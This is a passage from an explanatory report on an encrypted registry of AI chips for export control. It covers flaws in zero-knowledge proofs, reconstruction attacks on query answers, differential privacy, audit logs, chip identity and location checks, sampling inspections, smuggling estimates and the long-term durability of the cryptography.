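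### How proofs go wrong

Programmers write the statement to be proved as a circuit, which contains all the constraints that the secret data must satisfy. If they leave one out, a dishonest holder can use the omission to prove something false. Suppose a circuit adds up the site counts and compares a "total" with the limit, but no constraint forces that total to equal the sum. A dishonest holder could then enter any total it liked. Ordinary testing might never reveal the mistake, because an honest holder's proofs would all work. In 2019 Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments, found that it was missing such a constraint, which would have let anyone withdraw other people's money. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (2024) examined 141 vulnerabilities in real proof software and criticised the idea that such systems are "just math".

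The Fiat–Shamir transformation is another common source of errors. If the hash leaves out the holder's commitment, the holder can calculate the challenge first and work backwards to a commitment that fits, even though the number inside it breaks the rule. Bünz and colleagues credit Jim Miller with finding a critical flaw in how an earlier version of their paper described this transformation. In 2019, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that a similar mistake in the voting system then used by Swiss Post would have let someone alter votes and still produce a valid-looking proof of decryption. The hash should also include the holder's name and the date, so that nobody can copy another firm's proof or reuse an old one.

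Lewis and colleagues found a separate problem with the system's commitments, which would also affect a chip registry. If a chip holder knew that *h* = *g*^5, then *g*^*m* × *h*^*r* would equal *g*^(*m* + 5*r*). The holder could subtract 5,000 chips from *m* and add 1,000 to *r* without changing the commitment. Everyone therefore needs to be able to check that nobody chose *g* and *h* with a known relationship. One way to allow this check is to derive both from the hash of a public text.

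A valid proof can still check the wrong rule. The range proof above accepts a count of exactly 150,000 chips, so if the law said "fewer than 150,000", the regulator would have to start from *g*^149,999. It is harder to decide whether the count should include leased chips or those of a subsidiary. Russinovich and colleagues stress that the verifier must review how the program expresses the rule, because the verifier will never see the data the program ran on.

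The timing of the commitment also matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a procedure for certifying AI models in which the company sees the audit data before it commits to its model, which could let it tune the model to the test. Similarly, if a chip holder found out before filing its monthly root which serial numbers customs had seized, it could drop them from the list.

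### Use by agencies and courts

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) makes the main legal case for these proofs. It argues that companies often have to choose between revealing too much and failing to prove their point. In a lawsuit it describes, the political data firm TargetSmart said it had shown its program code and client information to a possible investor, which turned out to represent its chief competitor. A confidentiality agreement offers only damages after the harm is done, and a breach can be hard to prove. The paper suggests using zero-knowledge proofs for government oversight and in trade-secret lawsuits, including disputes over customer lists, which are much like chip inventories.

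*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) treats a proof as evidence that an auditor compares with the legal requirements, so someone still has to decide whether the holder complies. This approach seems right for chips. An agency's filing rules could specify the exact statement to be proved, the software and the parameters, and require an executive to sign a declaration that the inventory is complete. Lying about the inventory would then still be an offence, even if the proof was mathematically correct.

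Courts would probably find the proofs harder to use. They have little legal writing to draw on. In 2022, Bamberger and colleagues found only a few dozen mentions of zero-knowledge proofs in legal scholarship and two substantive discussions. If the parties disputed a proof in an American court, the side relying on it would probably need an expert to defend the method, and the other side would want to examine the circuit.

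A holder with 160,000 chips cannot make a valid proof, but the regulator cannot tell from a missing proof how many chips the holder has. The holder may be within the limit but have lost its random values. The rules would therefore have to penalise failure to file a proof in itself, just as they would penalise refusal to open a commitment. To prosecute a holder for exceeding the limit, the government would still need the power to make it open its records.

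## What the answers reveal and who may ask

Encrypting the records, even perfectly, does not limit what the answers reveal. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues distinguish input privacy from output privacy in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. A system has input privacy if it can process data that nobody involved can read, and output privacy if nobody can infer the data from the answers. Threshold encryption and MPC provide input privacy. Output privacy depends on which questions the system answers, how often and how precisely.

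### Subtracting one answer from another

Suppose the custodians publish the total number of registered chips every week. One week the total rises from 10,000,000 to 10,024,000, and the trade press reports that one cloud company took delivery of new chips that week. Any reader can subtract and conclude that the company received about 24,000 chips, even though the custodians never saw its count. Other deliveries and scrapped chips would make this estimate less accurate, but a competitor knows its own numbers exactly and could often estimate the rest.

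Yes-or-no answers can reveal just as much. If the regulator can choose the number in a limit check, it can find a holder's exact chip count by halving the possible range with each question. For a holder with at most 150,000 chips, it would first ask whether the count is above 75,000 and, if so, whether it is above 112,500. Continuing this way takes at most 18 questions.

Group totals are no safer if the asker can choose the groups. For the three holders with 120,000, 80,000 and 45,000 chips, the totals for each pair are 200,000, 165,000 and 125,000. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives 240,000, twice the largest holder's count.

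This kind of attack works even when the answers contain small errors. Suppose each of *n* entries is a secret yes or no, and an attacker can ask how many entries in any chosen group are yes. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if every answer is wrong by much less than √*n*, the attacker can recover almost all the secrets by asking enough questions and solving the resulting equations approximately. For 300 holders, √*n* is about 17, so answers accurate to within one or two holders could eventually reveal which of them had a particular chip model. The theorem is about large lists, so 17 is only a rough guide. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* credits this discovery with leading directly to differential privacy, a method of adding noise to answers.

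### Counting matches again and again

Even if a matching protocol reveals only the number of matches, an official who can repeat the query with different lists can work out which chips a holder has. For example, if the holder has three of eight chips, the official can query smaller groups of the eight until each count is either zero or the size of the group, meaning the holder has none or all of the chips in it.

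*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of this leak. In a simulation of COVID-19 contact tracing, its better attack identified an average of 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs of the protocol. *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan) improved the method for cases with a strict limit on queries. In its example of eight entries with three matches, a second query about two entries determines the status of 0.93 entries on average, compared with 0.57 for a query about four. Its attacks also worked on real shopping records and COVID-19 test records, including in an experiment limited to ten queries a day.

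Combining lists can be riskier still. Two governments might want to merge their lists of suspicious chips without revealing which serial numbers both already had. Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Output*, showed that one government could find all the shared numbers in two runs. That government splits its own list in half and submits one half each time. If a number from the half it held back appears in the merged list, it must have come from the other government. The attack took about three seconds at most when the other list had a million entries. A protocol with malicious security does not prevent this, because the attacker follows every step and only chooses which numbers to submit.

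### How much noise hides a holder

Differential privacy limits how much any answer can depend on one record. For any two versions of the registry that differ in one record, and any possible answer,

P(answer from version 1) ≤ *e*^ε × P(answer from version 2).

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 1, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 2.7, so someone who thought both versions equally likely could become at most 73 percent sure of one of them.

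The usual way to achieve this for a total goes back to Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. The custodians add random noise *z*, positive or negative, with a probability proportional to

*e*^(−ε|*z*| / Δ),

where Δ is the most that one record can change the answer. The average error is then Δ/ε.

If a record means one chip, Δ is 1. At ε = 1, the published total would be wrong by one chip on average, and by more than three about one time in 20. But a total of 10,024,003 still reveals the delivery of 24,000 chips, so noise this small protects nothing that a holder cares about.

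If a record means all of one holder's chips, and a holder can have up to a million, Δ is 1,000,000. The average error is then a million chips in a total of 10 million, and the error exceeds three million one time in 20. The noise hides the delivery but makes the total nearly useless.

Capping each holder's contribution would reduce the noise but undercount the largest holders. Suppose ten holders have 800,000 chips each and the other 290 share 2 million. With a cap of 100,000, the average noise falls to 100,000, but the capped total is 3 million instead of 10 million. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the same dilemma in American business statistics, where one hospital or large shop can provide most of the jobs in a rural area.

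Another approach gives large firms weaker protection. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) argues that this is acceptable because such firms often have to make public statements about the same figures. The approach is a poor fit for chip registries, because the largest holders are the ones a foreign intelligence service would most like to find.

The most promising alternative for a registry is to hide where each holder's count falls within a range, rather than hide the holder's existence, which is usually public. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring the range in square roots, which gives larger firms a range that is wider in chips but narrower as a share of their count. If the cloud company had 120,000 chips before its delivery and 144,000 afterwards,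 the square roots are 346 and 379, a difference of 33. The custodians could take the square root of the total, add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 33, and square the result. The average error would be about 170,000 chips, or 1.7 percent of the total. At that setting, a test for the delivery with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect a real delivery at most 26 percent of the time.

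These figures are for a single answer. If the custodians add fresh noise every week, an observer can average the answers to cancel it out, so each answer needs more noise to keep the same protection over a year.

| Question | What the noise hides | Average error, one answer | Average error, each of 52 weekly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | One chip | 1 chip | 52 chips |
| How many chips are there? | Any holder with up to a million chips | 1 million chips | 52 million chips |
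| How many chips are there? | Whether a holder with 120,000 chips has bought 24,000 more | 170,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
| How many holders have more than 50,000 chips? | Any holder | 1 holder | 52 holders |

The table uses ε = 1 and the simple rule that Jiang and colleagues apply, under which noise grows in proportion to the number of answers. The third row instead uses the measure of Webb and colleagues, under which noise grows with the square root of the number of answers. Publishing that total four times a year instead of 52 would cut the error to about 330,000.

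Noise therefore works best for occasional public statistics that count holders, since even the largest holder can change such a count by only one. It can also disguise a single purchase in a quarterly total, but hiding a very large holder's whole inventory in a total of chips would take so much noise that the total would no longer be useful.

Noise also hinders enforcement. A regulator looking for 400,000 missing chips could not rely on a total with an average error of a million, and a yes-or-no answer with ε = 1 would be wrong 27 percent of the time. The regulator should get exact answers to such questions, and other rules have to limit what it can ask.

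Organisations including the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy. NIST calls it relatively mature but says a lack of standards makes it harder to use. NIST has also published guidelines for judging vendors' claims.

### Limits on questions

The simplest control is a fixed list of questions. If the law sets the limit at 150,000 chips, the software can refuse to test any other number, and the regulator gets one yes-or-no answer per holder instead of 18. Someone must still decide who may change the list, which Bluemke and colleagues call flow governance. Sharemind requires every host to install a new calculation. This is slow but useful here, because the answer to a question that looks harmless may reveal a holder's count when combined with earlier answers.

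A minimum group size, such as the five employers required in the Boston wage study, prevents the most obvious disclosures. The minimum fails if one member dominates the group. If five holders have 120,000, 500, 500, 500 and 500 chips, their total of 122,000 gives the largest holder's count to within 2 percent. The minimum also fails if someone can compare overlapping groups. An official who wants to know whether a holder has a particular chip could submit it with 20 others the holder is known to have, and see whether the count is 20 or 21.

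Statistical agencies try to prevent such comparisons by withholding further figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics suppresses about 60 percent of the 3.6 million figures in its quarterly census of employment and wages, according to Webb and colleagues. They warn that someone could still undo the protection of one state's data by combining the bureau's tables with a separate release by another state. Regulators in Washington and Brussels that each published chip totals could likewise undo each other's protections unless they planned their releases together.

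Rate limits slow attacks that need many queries but do nothing against an attack that needs only two. An official can also get around them by asking colleagues or other agencies to submit some of the queries. Raguso and colleagues argue that a limit should be based on a proof of how many queries any attack would need, because attacks are likely to improve on the best one known today.

Approval by a second body suits seizure lookups better, because the number of legitimate queries depends on how many chips customs finds. The court that signs each query in the lookup design described earlier can ask to see the hardware first. But the court also knows the serial numbers, which creates what Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem, in which each overseer becomes another well-informed party that someone has to watch.

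### A public log of secret queries

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a way for the public to check secret official actions without seeing them. Its example is the court orders that American police use to get customers' data from technology companies. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects do not find out, and many stay sealed because the court forgets about them. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests for data from American law enforcement agencies.

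The design uses an append-only public log, much like those for web certificates:

1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to the request they send to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the order covers them.
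4. Anyone can check the proofs, and can ask the judge to open the order once the seal has expired.

The courts also use MPC to publish statistics, such as the number of orders or how many judges issued more than ten orders to Google. Each judge splits a figure into 12 shares and sends one to each of 12 appeal courts, which compute the statistic. The judges don't have to stay online, and each judge's figure stays secret as long as one appeal court is honest.

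Frankle and colleagues tested the system on one 16-core computer, using invented figures for the statistics. Computing a total for 1,000 judges, slightly more than the whole federal judiciary, took less than 20 seconds. Counting the judges above a threshold took tens of minutes for large groups. Each proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking a proof that a request matched one particular order took a few milliseconds. The police could also prove that a request matched one of 1,000 orders without showing which, and checking that proof took about a third of a second. Stephen Smith, a federal judge whose ideas inspired the system, called it a proof of concept and hoped that court administrators would embrace it, according to MIT CSAIL (2018).

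The same log would also work for a chip registry. The court would post a commitment to each batch of seized serial numbers, and the regulator would prove that its blinded queries came from an approved batch. The custodians would answer only queries with a valid entry in the log. After two years, say, the court would open the entry, and a holder could then learn that customs had looked up its chips.

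Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that the police and a company could collude to exchange data without logging the exchange. A registry with a divided key protects better against this, because an unlogged query would succeed only if enough custodians were also dishonest.

Even an unreadable log reveals when officials are active. A smuggler whose container is late might see a new entry and guess that a query caused the delay. The regulator could add dummy entries to keep the weekly total constant, but the log would then no longer show how many queries were real. The custodians could publish that number once a year, along with the number of queries that found a match.

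### A regulator that breaks the rules

In 2016, the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Digital signatures would make such forgery much harder, but they would not stop an official from misleading a judge.

An official could map the registry without looking up every chip, because a large customer probably receives many chips with neighbouring serial numbers. If one lookup in every thousand numbers were enough to identify the main holders, 10,000 lookups would cover 10 million chips. At 500 lookups a week, that would take 20 weeks. Requiring court approval would stop this if the court insisted on seeing the seized hardware instead of approving every customs request. An auditor could also notice the extra lookups by comparing the number of approved queries with the number of chips in the customs warehouse.

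An intruder in the regulator's network could do the same with a real officer's account. The intruder could also read serial numbers before the software blinds them and read the answers after it decrypts them. Custodians would see only properly formed requests. Comparing the log with officers' own case files could expose queries that nobody remembers making, but only after the intruder has the answers.

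A government that controls the regulator and the court can approve its own queries, and may also be able to compel the custodians. Raguso and colleagues warn that promises not to collude can fail under a subpoena or pressure from a regulator. A foreign custodian would be harder to compel, but this protects the records only if the key cannot work without that custodian's share.

Attackers could also target old answers. Once the regulator has decrypted a record, it can keep a copy, and changing the registry's keys later will not make that copy unreadable. If the regulator kept every answer from years of seizures and investigations, it would gradually build a readable list of its own. The rules should therefore require it to delete answers when a case closes. Auditors would have to inspect its computers to confirm the deletion, because the cryptography cannot prove that no copy remains.

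## Whether the encrypted records are true and complete

Cryptography can guarantee that a calculation was done correctly, but not that the records it used are true. A holder that has secretly sold 20,000 of its 120,000 chips can still list all 120,000 and file a valid proof that it is within the limit of 150,000. The custodians will then add its count to the national total without noticing that it is false.

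A registry needs different checks to catch entries that were false when the holder filed them, chips that are missing from it, and entries that became outdated when the chip moved.

| Fault | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | A front company lists chips that it has already passed to smugglers | A challenge to the chip's internal key, or an inspection |
| Missing chip | A company buys 2,000 chips and registers none of them | The maker's production list, the seller's report, or a search for undeclared sites |
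| Out-of-date entry | A chip was in Malaysia on the filing date and has since left | A location check, an inspection, or a report of the transfer |

### Records from the factory

If the maker signs every serial number, a holder cannot invent chips and can prove that its entries are signed without revealing them. But the signature doesn't show where a chip is now. A holder that sells a chip to a smuggler can keep a copy of the signature and go on listing the chip.

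The maker's production list is more useful for finding missing chips. If the custodians privately match it with the holders' lists, they can identify every chip that left the factory but that no holder claims. The last seller's report then shows which buyer should have registered it. Smugglers can get around this by having a front company claim the chip, but that claim is a false entry, which an inspector can test.

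All of this requires a complete production list. In *Part III* of a study of security processors for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose putting cameras and representatives of rival blocs in the factories. They would also register the factories and some of the manufacturing equipment, so that inspectors could look for unregistered production. About one in 1,000 finished devices would undergo detailed testing. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) review the defences against tampering during manufacture and find that none gives enough protection on its own.

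### A key inside the chip

Serial numbers on labels are easy to copy. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen quoted a December 2024 investigation by The Information into smugglers who had already sent their Supermicro servers to China. When the smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they put copies of the servers' serial numbers on other machines, which would have passed an inspection that only compared numbers with a list.

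A private key inside the chip makes this harder:

1. At the factory, the maker puts the key in a protected part of the chip and signs a certificate that links the matching public key to the serial number.
2. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the certificate.

A machine with a copied label would fail the last step, and a recorded answer would not match the new random number. But a computer in the inspected building could forward the number to the real chip in another country and return the chip's answer, so the inspector also has to time the reply.

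Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key. Tee and Happel therefore propose recognising chips by their hardware fingerprints in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. A registry would need far stronger evidence, because with 10 million chips, a one-in-a-million chance of confusing any two would mean that each chip could be mistaken for about ten others.

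### Location from signal delay

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and receives the signed reply 4 milliseconds later, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. Radio links can be up to 50% faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator would assume 600 kilometres. From the nearest part of China, about 2,000 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre. The chip's holder can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early, so it can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

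*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found this method harder to fool than GPS but less precise. It estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It also suggested combining the checks with a central chip registry. That makes sense, because a measured location is useful only if the regulator knows where the chip is supposed to be.

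Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

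Location checks could also create the readable map that the encryption was meant to prevent, because the servers' operator would learn each chip's identity and rough position. To avoid this, the servers would have to time replies without learning which chip had answered, and the holder would have to prove that every chip on its hidden list had recently replied from a permitted area. Nobody seems to have tried this combination.

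### Two reviews of the methods

CSET's 2026 study compared five checks: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained the findings to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* A good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

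The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in delay checks and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar's 2026 review for the IAPS, covers methods that could be ready within about a year. Avellar is more accepting of video, which he or she considers cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, for instance with AI-generated footage. The review argues that an imperfect check can still be worthwhile if it makes cheating more expensive. That is reasonable for export enforcement, which aims to reduce smuggling, but less so for a treaty between rivals, since a government can afford to stage a very good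 video.

Avellar also points out that delay checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored. A chip in a crate cannot answer a challenge, and it may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, so this gap is large. During that time, a registry would have to rely on matching reports from sellers and buyers and on people counting boxes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice of having employees follow chips from the factory and account for every sealed crate, which was expensive and open to abuse.

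Inspections would also require staff, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar suggests that independent auditors could share the work, but the bureau has no system for accrediting them.

### Inspecting a random sample

To inspect a hidden inventory, the regulator can pick random positions in the holder's committed list, have the holder open those entries, and send inspectors to find the chips. If 1 percent of the declared chips are absent, the chance that all 300 chips in a random sample are present is

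0.99^300 = 0.049,

so the inspectors will find at least one gap with 95 percent probability. For the holder with 120,000 chips, the numbers are:

| Chips absent | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (10 percent) | Almost 100 percent | 29 |
| 1,200 (1 percent) | 95 percent | About 300 |
| 120 (0.1 percent) | 26 percent | About 3,000 |

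The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the inventory, so inspectors could check 300 chips at each of 300 holders, or 90,000 in total. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check about 1,000 chips per year, and at that rate 90 inspectors could do this once a year. Little privacy would be lost, since even monthly samples of 300 would reveal at most 3 percent of the large holder's inventory in a year.

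The arithmetic depends on the holder being unable to prepare for the visit. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample after the holder has filed its list, arrive at short notice, and test that each chip holds its cryptographic key instead of reading its label.

Out-of-date entries can make an honest holder fail a check. Suppose 2 percent of chips change site or owner each month and holders update their lists monthly. On an average day, about 1 percent of entries would be out of date, so an honest holder would fail a 300-chip check 95 percent of the time. To avoid this, holders would have to report a move before it happened, and the registry would have to mark chips in transit or under repair. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would also stop holders from claiming that every missing chip had broken down.

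### Chips that nobody declared

Sampling declared chips never finds undeclared ones, so if the holder had another 40,000 chips in an unlisted warehouse, inspectors would have to look for the warehouse. Aarne and Petrie recommend random visits to data centres to search for unregistered clusters, and expect intelligence agencies to look for secret sites, as they have for undeclared nuclear facilities. Under the treaty escrow, a suspicious government could also demand to inspect a place the other side had declared empty. Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be very hard to prove that a government has no secret data centre.

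According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the largest sites use too much power and space to hide, but a developer could divide its hardware among many small ones. Rahman examined a proposed treaty that would require registration only for clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. In his simulation, 34 clusters of 16 chips, costing about $31 million, could complete a training run of 10^25 operations over ordinary internet connections. A chip registry has an advantage over a cluster registry, since those 544 chips would still be on the maker's production list. It loses that advantage if the rules exempt small buyers and nobody checks whether several of them belong to the same owner.

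### The smuggling estimates

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't name the source. It is most likely Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose central estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 378,000 chips, with computing power equivalent to 452,000 H100s. The second figure is closer to Tavenner's, but it isn't a count of chips.

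Nobody has counted these chips, so Epoch AI's researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they started with alleged diversions of about 157,000 chips from indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They based the second estimate on the number of sellers in China and their sales.

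The second method follows CNAS (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, and ChinaTalk also built on that study. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. The researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. The three estimates therefore share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems.

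### Which cases a registry would have caught

Two cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 80,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, through a front company that sent servers on to China. If Supermicro and the front company had both reported the sales, their records would have matched, and the registry would have listed the front company as the holder. Only an inspection or a location check could have revealed that most of the chips were gone.

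The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at its sites. If Megaspeed had declared only 86,000, a comparison with its purchases would have exposed the gap without anyone visiting. If it had declared all 136,000, ten random checks would have found a missing chip with 99 percent probability. (The allegations remain unproven, and the missing chips may not have gone to China.)

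The registry's records alone would therefore have caught few of the smuggled chips, but records combined with surprise inspections could have caught most of the known ones. Encryption makes little difference, because a readable registry would have contained the same false entries. Small cases, such as one on Epoch AI's list involving a college student with six chips, would probably have escaped either kind of registry.

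Matching also works only if both sides report. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This comparison would not have been possible with a registry of exported chips, because the Chinese buyers would not have reported to it.

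### Older chips

According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors support the signed self-reports used by its tracking software. Epoch AI's estimates imply that roughly two thirds of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 were older models. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 processors, which would be only about 1 percent of the invented registry.

Inspectors might still recognise a chip that has no protected key by its hardware fingerprint, but they would first have to measure the fingerprint in the owner's data centre. They could not do that for a chip already in China.

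Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on makers' sales records and government registries. They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies own most of the chips and already keep export records. For chips without keys, the registry would then depend mostly on physical inspections. Inspectors would need to take larger samples of these chips and give less warning before visits, and these chips would remain the easiest to replace with fakes until they were too old to matter.

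### When analysts cannot browse

Much of the evidence on smuggling comes from people who combined records without knowing exactly what they would find. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace chips that probably reached China, including through university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also mapped the ownership of a company, apparently Megaspeed, that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

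An analyst cannot work this way in an encrypted registry, where nobody can scroll through the buyers and notice that nine new companies share an address. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Anyone who saw the buyer's business next to the size of its orders might have asked why it wanted the chips.

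Honest mistakes are also harder to spot, as they are when custodians match transfers privately. If one entry in 1,000 were wrong, a registry of 10 million chips would contain 10,000 errors, and investigating them all would require opening many innocent companies' records.

Supporters of encryption can reply that the custodians could run agreed tests on the hidden data and, with a court's approval, open only the cases those tests flag. This works well for known patterns, such as shared addresses, sudden jumps in orders, or a company with more chips than its site has power to run. A test for the last pattern might have flagged the front company in the Supermicro case, which prosecutors say could not store or use most of the servers it bought.

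It works less well when an investigator needs to follow a lead. Tracing a chip through a server manufacturer, a distributor, a reseller and a front company could require four orders. If each took a week, the smugglers would have a month to empty their warehouse. A single order could cover everyone within two steps of the suspect, but if each holder traded with 20 others, that could open the records of all 300.

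The procedure also cannot flag a pattern that nobody has thought to test for. Analysts could develop new tests from opened cases, but they would mostly learn about smuggling methods that had already failed. A small team could be allowed to browse records several years old, with the sites removed because data centres rarely move. That would help them discover new patterns, though too late to stop the first smugglers who used them.

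Even so, the loss may be smaller than it first appears. According to Tavenner, the export bureau's leads come from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas checks. None of these would have to be encrypted along with the registry. Kondi found the smuggling routes without a chip registry. Investigators could still look for suspicious companies in those sources, then use the registry to check what a suspect had declared.

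## How long the encryption can be relied on

An intelligence service that copies an encrypted registry today can keep the copy until someone finds a way to decrypt it. The US National Security Agency (2026) warned on December 2 that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. The encrypted records of 10 million chips would take 2.8 gigabytes, so storing them for decades would cost almost nothing. The registry's operator cannot recall a copy or change its encryption, so the encryption has to last as long as the records are worth reading.

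### How long the records matter

A competitor gains little from learning a purchase plan once the chips have arrived. A data centre's location stays sensitive for much longer, because the building may operate for 20 years and its owner usually replaces old chips with new ones on the same site. The periods in the table are rough estimates.

| Information | Sensitive for | Value in 2032 of a copy made in 2027 |
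|---|---|---|
| Planned purchases | 1 to 2 years | Almost none |
| Serial numbers that customs has looked up | Until the case closes | Little |
| Which chips a holder has | About 5 years, until it replaces them | Some |
| Who supplies whom | 5 to 10 years | Some |
| Sites of data centres | 20 years or more | High, except for sites already public |

The time needed to change algorithms adds to these periods. If a registry used elliptic curves (the modern setting for ElGamal encryption) until 2030, those curves would have to remain unbroken until 2050 to protect the site records it accepted that year.

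### Secrecy and soundness

A later break in the cryptography can expose records that were encrypted earlier, but it mostly cannot undermine the soundness of earlier checks, meaning their protection against false proofs. If the regulator checked a holder's proof in 2027 and nobody could forge such proofs until 2035, the 2027 result remains valid.

In a Pedersen commitment C = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, every possible count *m* has some *r* that gives the same C, so no amount of computing power can recover the count from C alone. But this also means a holder could open C to a false count if it could calculate the matching *r*, which it cannot do while elliptic curves remain secure. Deriving *g* and *h* from a public text stops anyone from choosing the relationship between them, but not from calculating it once elliptic curves are broken. A holder with 160,000 chips could then open its commitment as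 120,000, and the same calculation would work for all 300 holders.

ElGamal encryption has the opposite weakness. Each ciphertext fits only one message, so nobody can open it falsely, but anyone who computes the private key can read it. No commitment can be unconditionally safe against both false openings and disclosure, because if C fits every count, false openings exist, and if it fits only one, enough computing power will find that count.

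Holders could protect their old Pedersen commitments by also filing a hash of *m*, *r* and a fresh random value while the commitments are still sound. A later opening would have to match both the commitment and the hash.

### What each technique rests on

| Technique | Rests on | What happens if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold ElGamal, including encrypted totals | Elliptic curves | Anyone with a copy can read every record |
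| Oblivious hash | Elliptic curves | Anyone with the list of tags can test serial numbers against it, but old queries stay hidden |
| Pedersen commitments, Bulletproofs, Groth16 | Elliptic curves | Holders can prove false counts, but old counts stay hidden |
| Most signatures in use today | Elliptic curves or factoring | Outsiders can forge records and chip identities |
| Private information retrieval with one server | Lattices | The server can read any queries it has recorded |
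| Hash commitments, Merkle trees, STARKs | Hash functions | Holders can change old entries or prove false statements |
| Secret sharing | Enough honest custodians | Colluding custodians can read everything, but computing power alone reveals nothing |

Splitting the ElGamal key among custodians does not protect against this kind of attack. The public key determines the private key, so an attacker who can solve the mathematical problem doesn't need any of the shares. In the toy example, the attacker would only have to find that 14 is 8^5 modulo 103. One such calculation would let the attacker decrypt all 10 million records.

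With the oblivious hash, the attacker could compute the key from the maker's published value, then calculate the tag of every possible serial number and decrypt the labels. This makes it riskier to let each customs service download the full list of tags, because the attacker could steal any of the copies.

Secret sharing has a practical weakness in the links between holders and custodians. An eavesdropper who records all three encrypted streams of shares and later breaks the encryption can add the shares together and read the counts. Delivering one custodian's shares on a disk would prevent this, as would better encryption on the links. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, a lattice-based method of agreeing on keys, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

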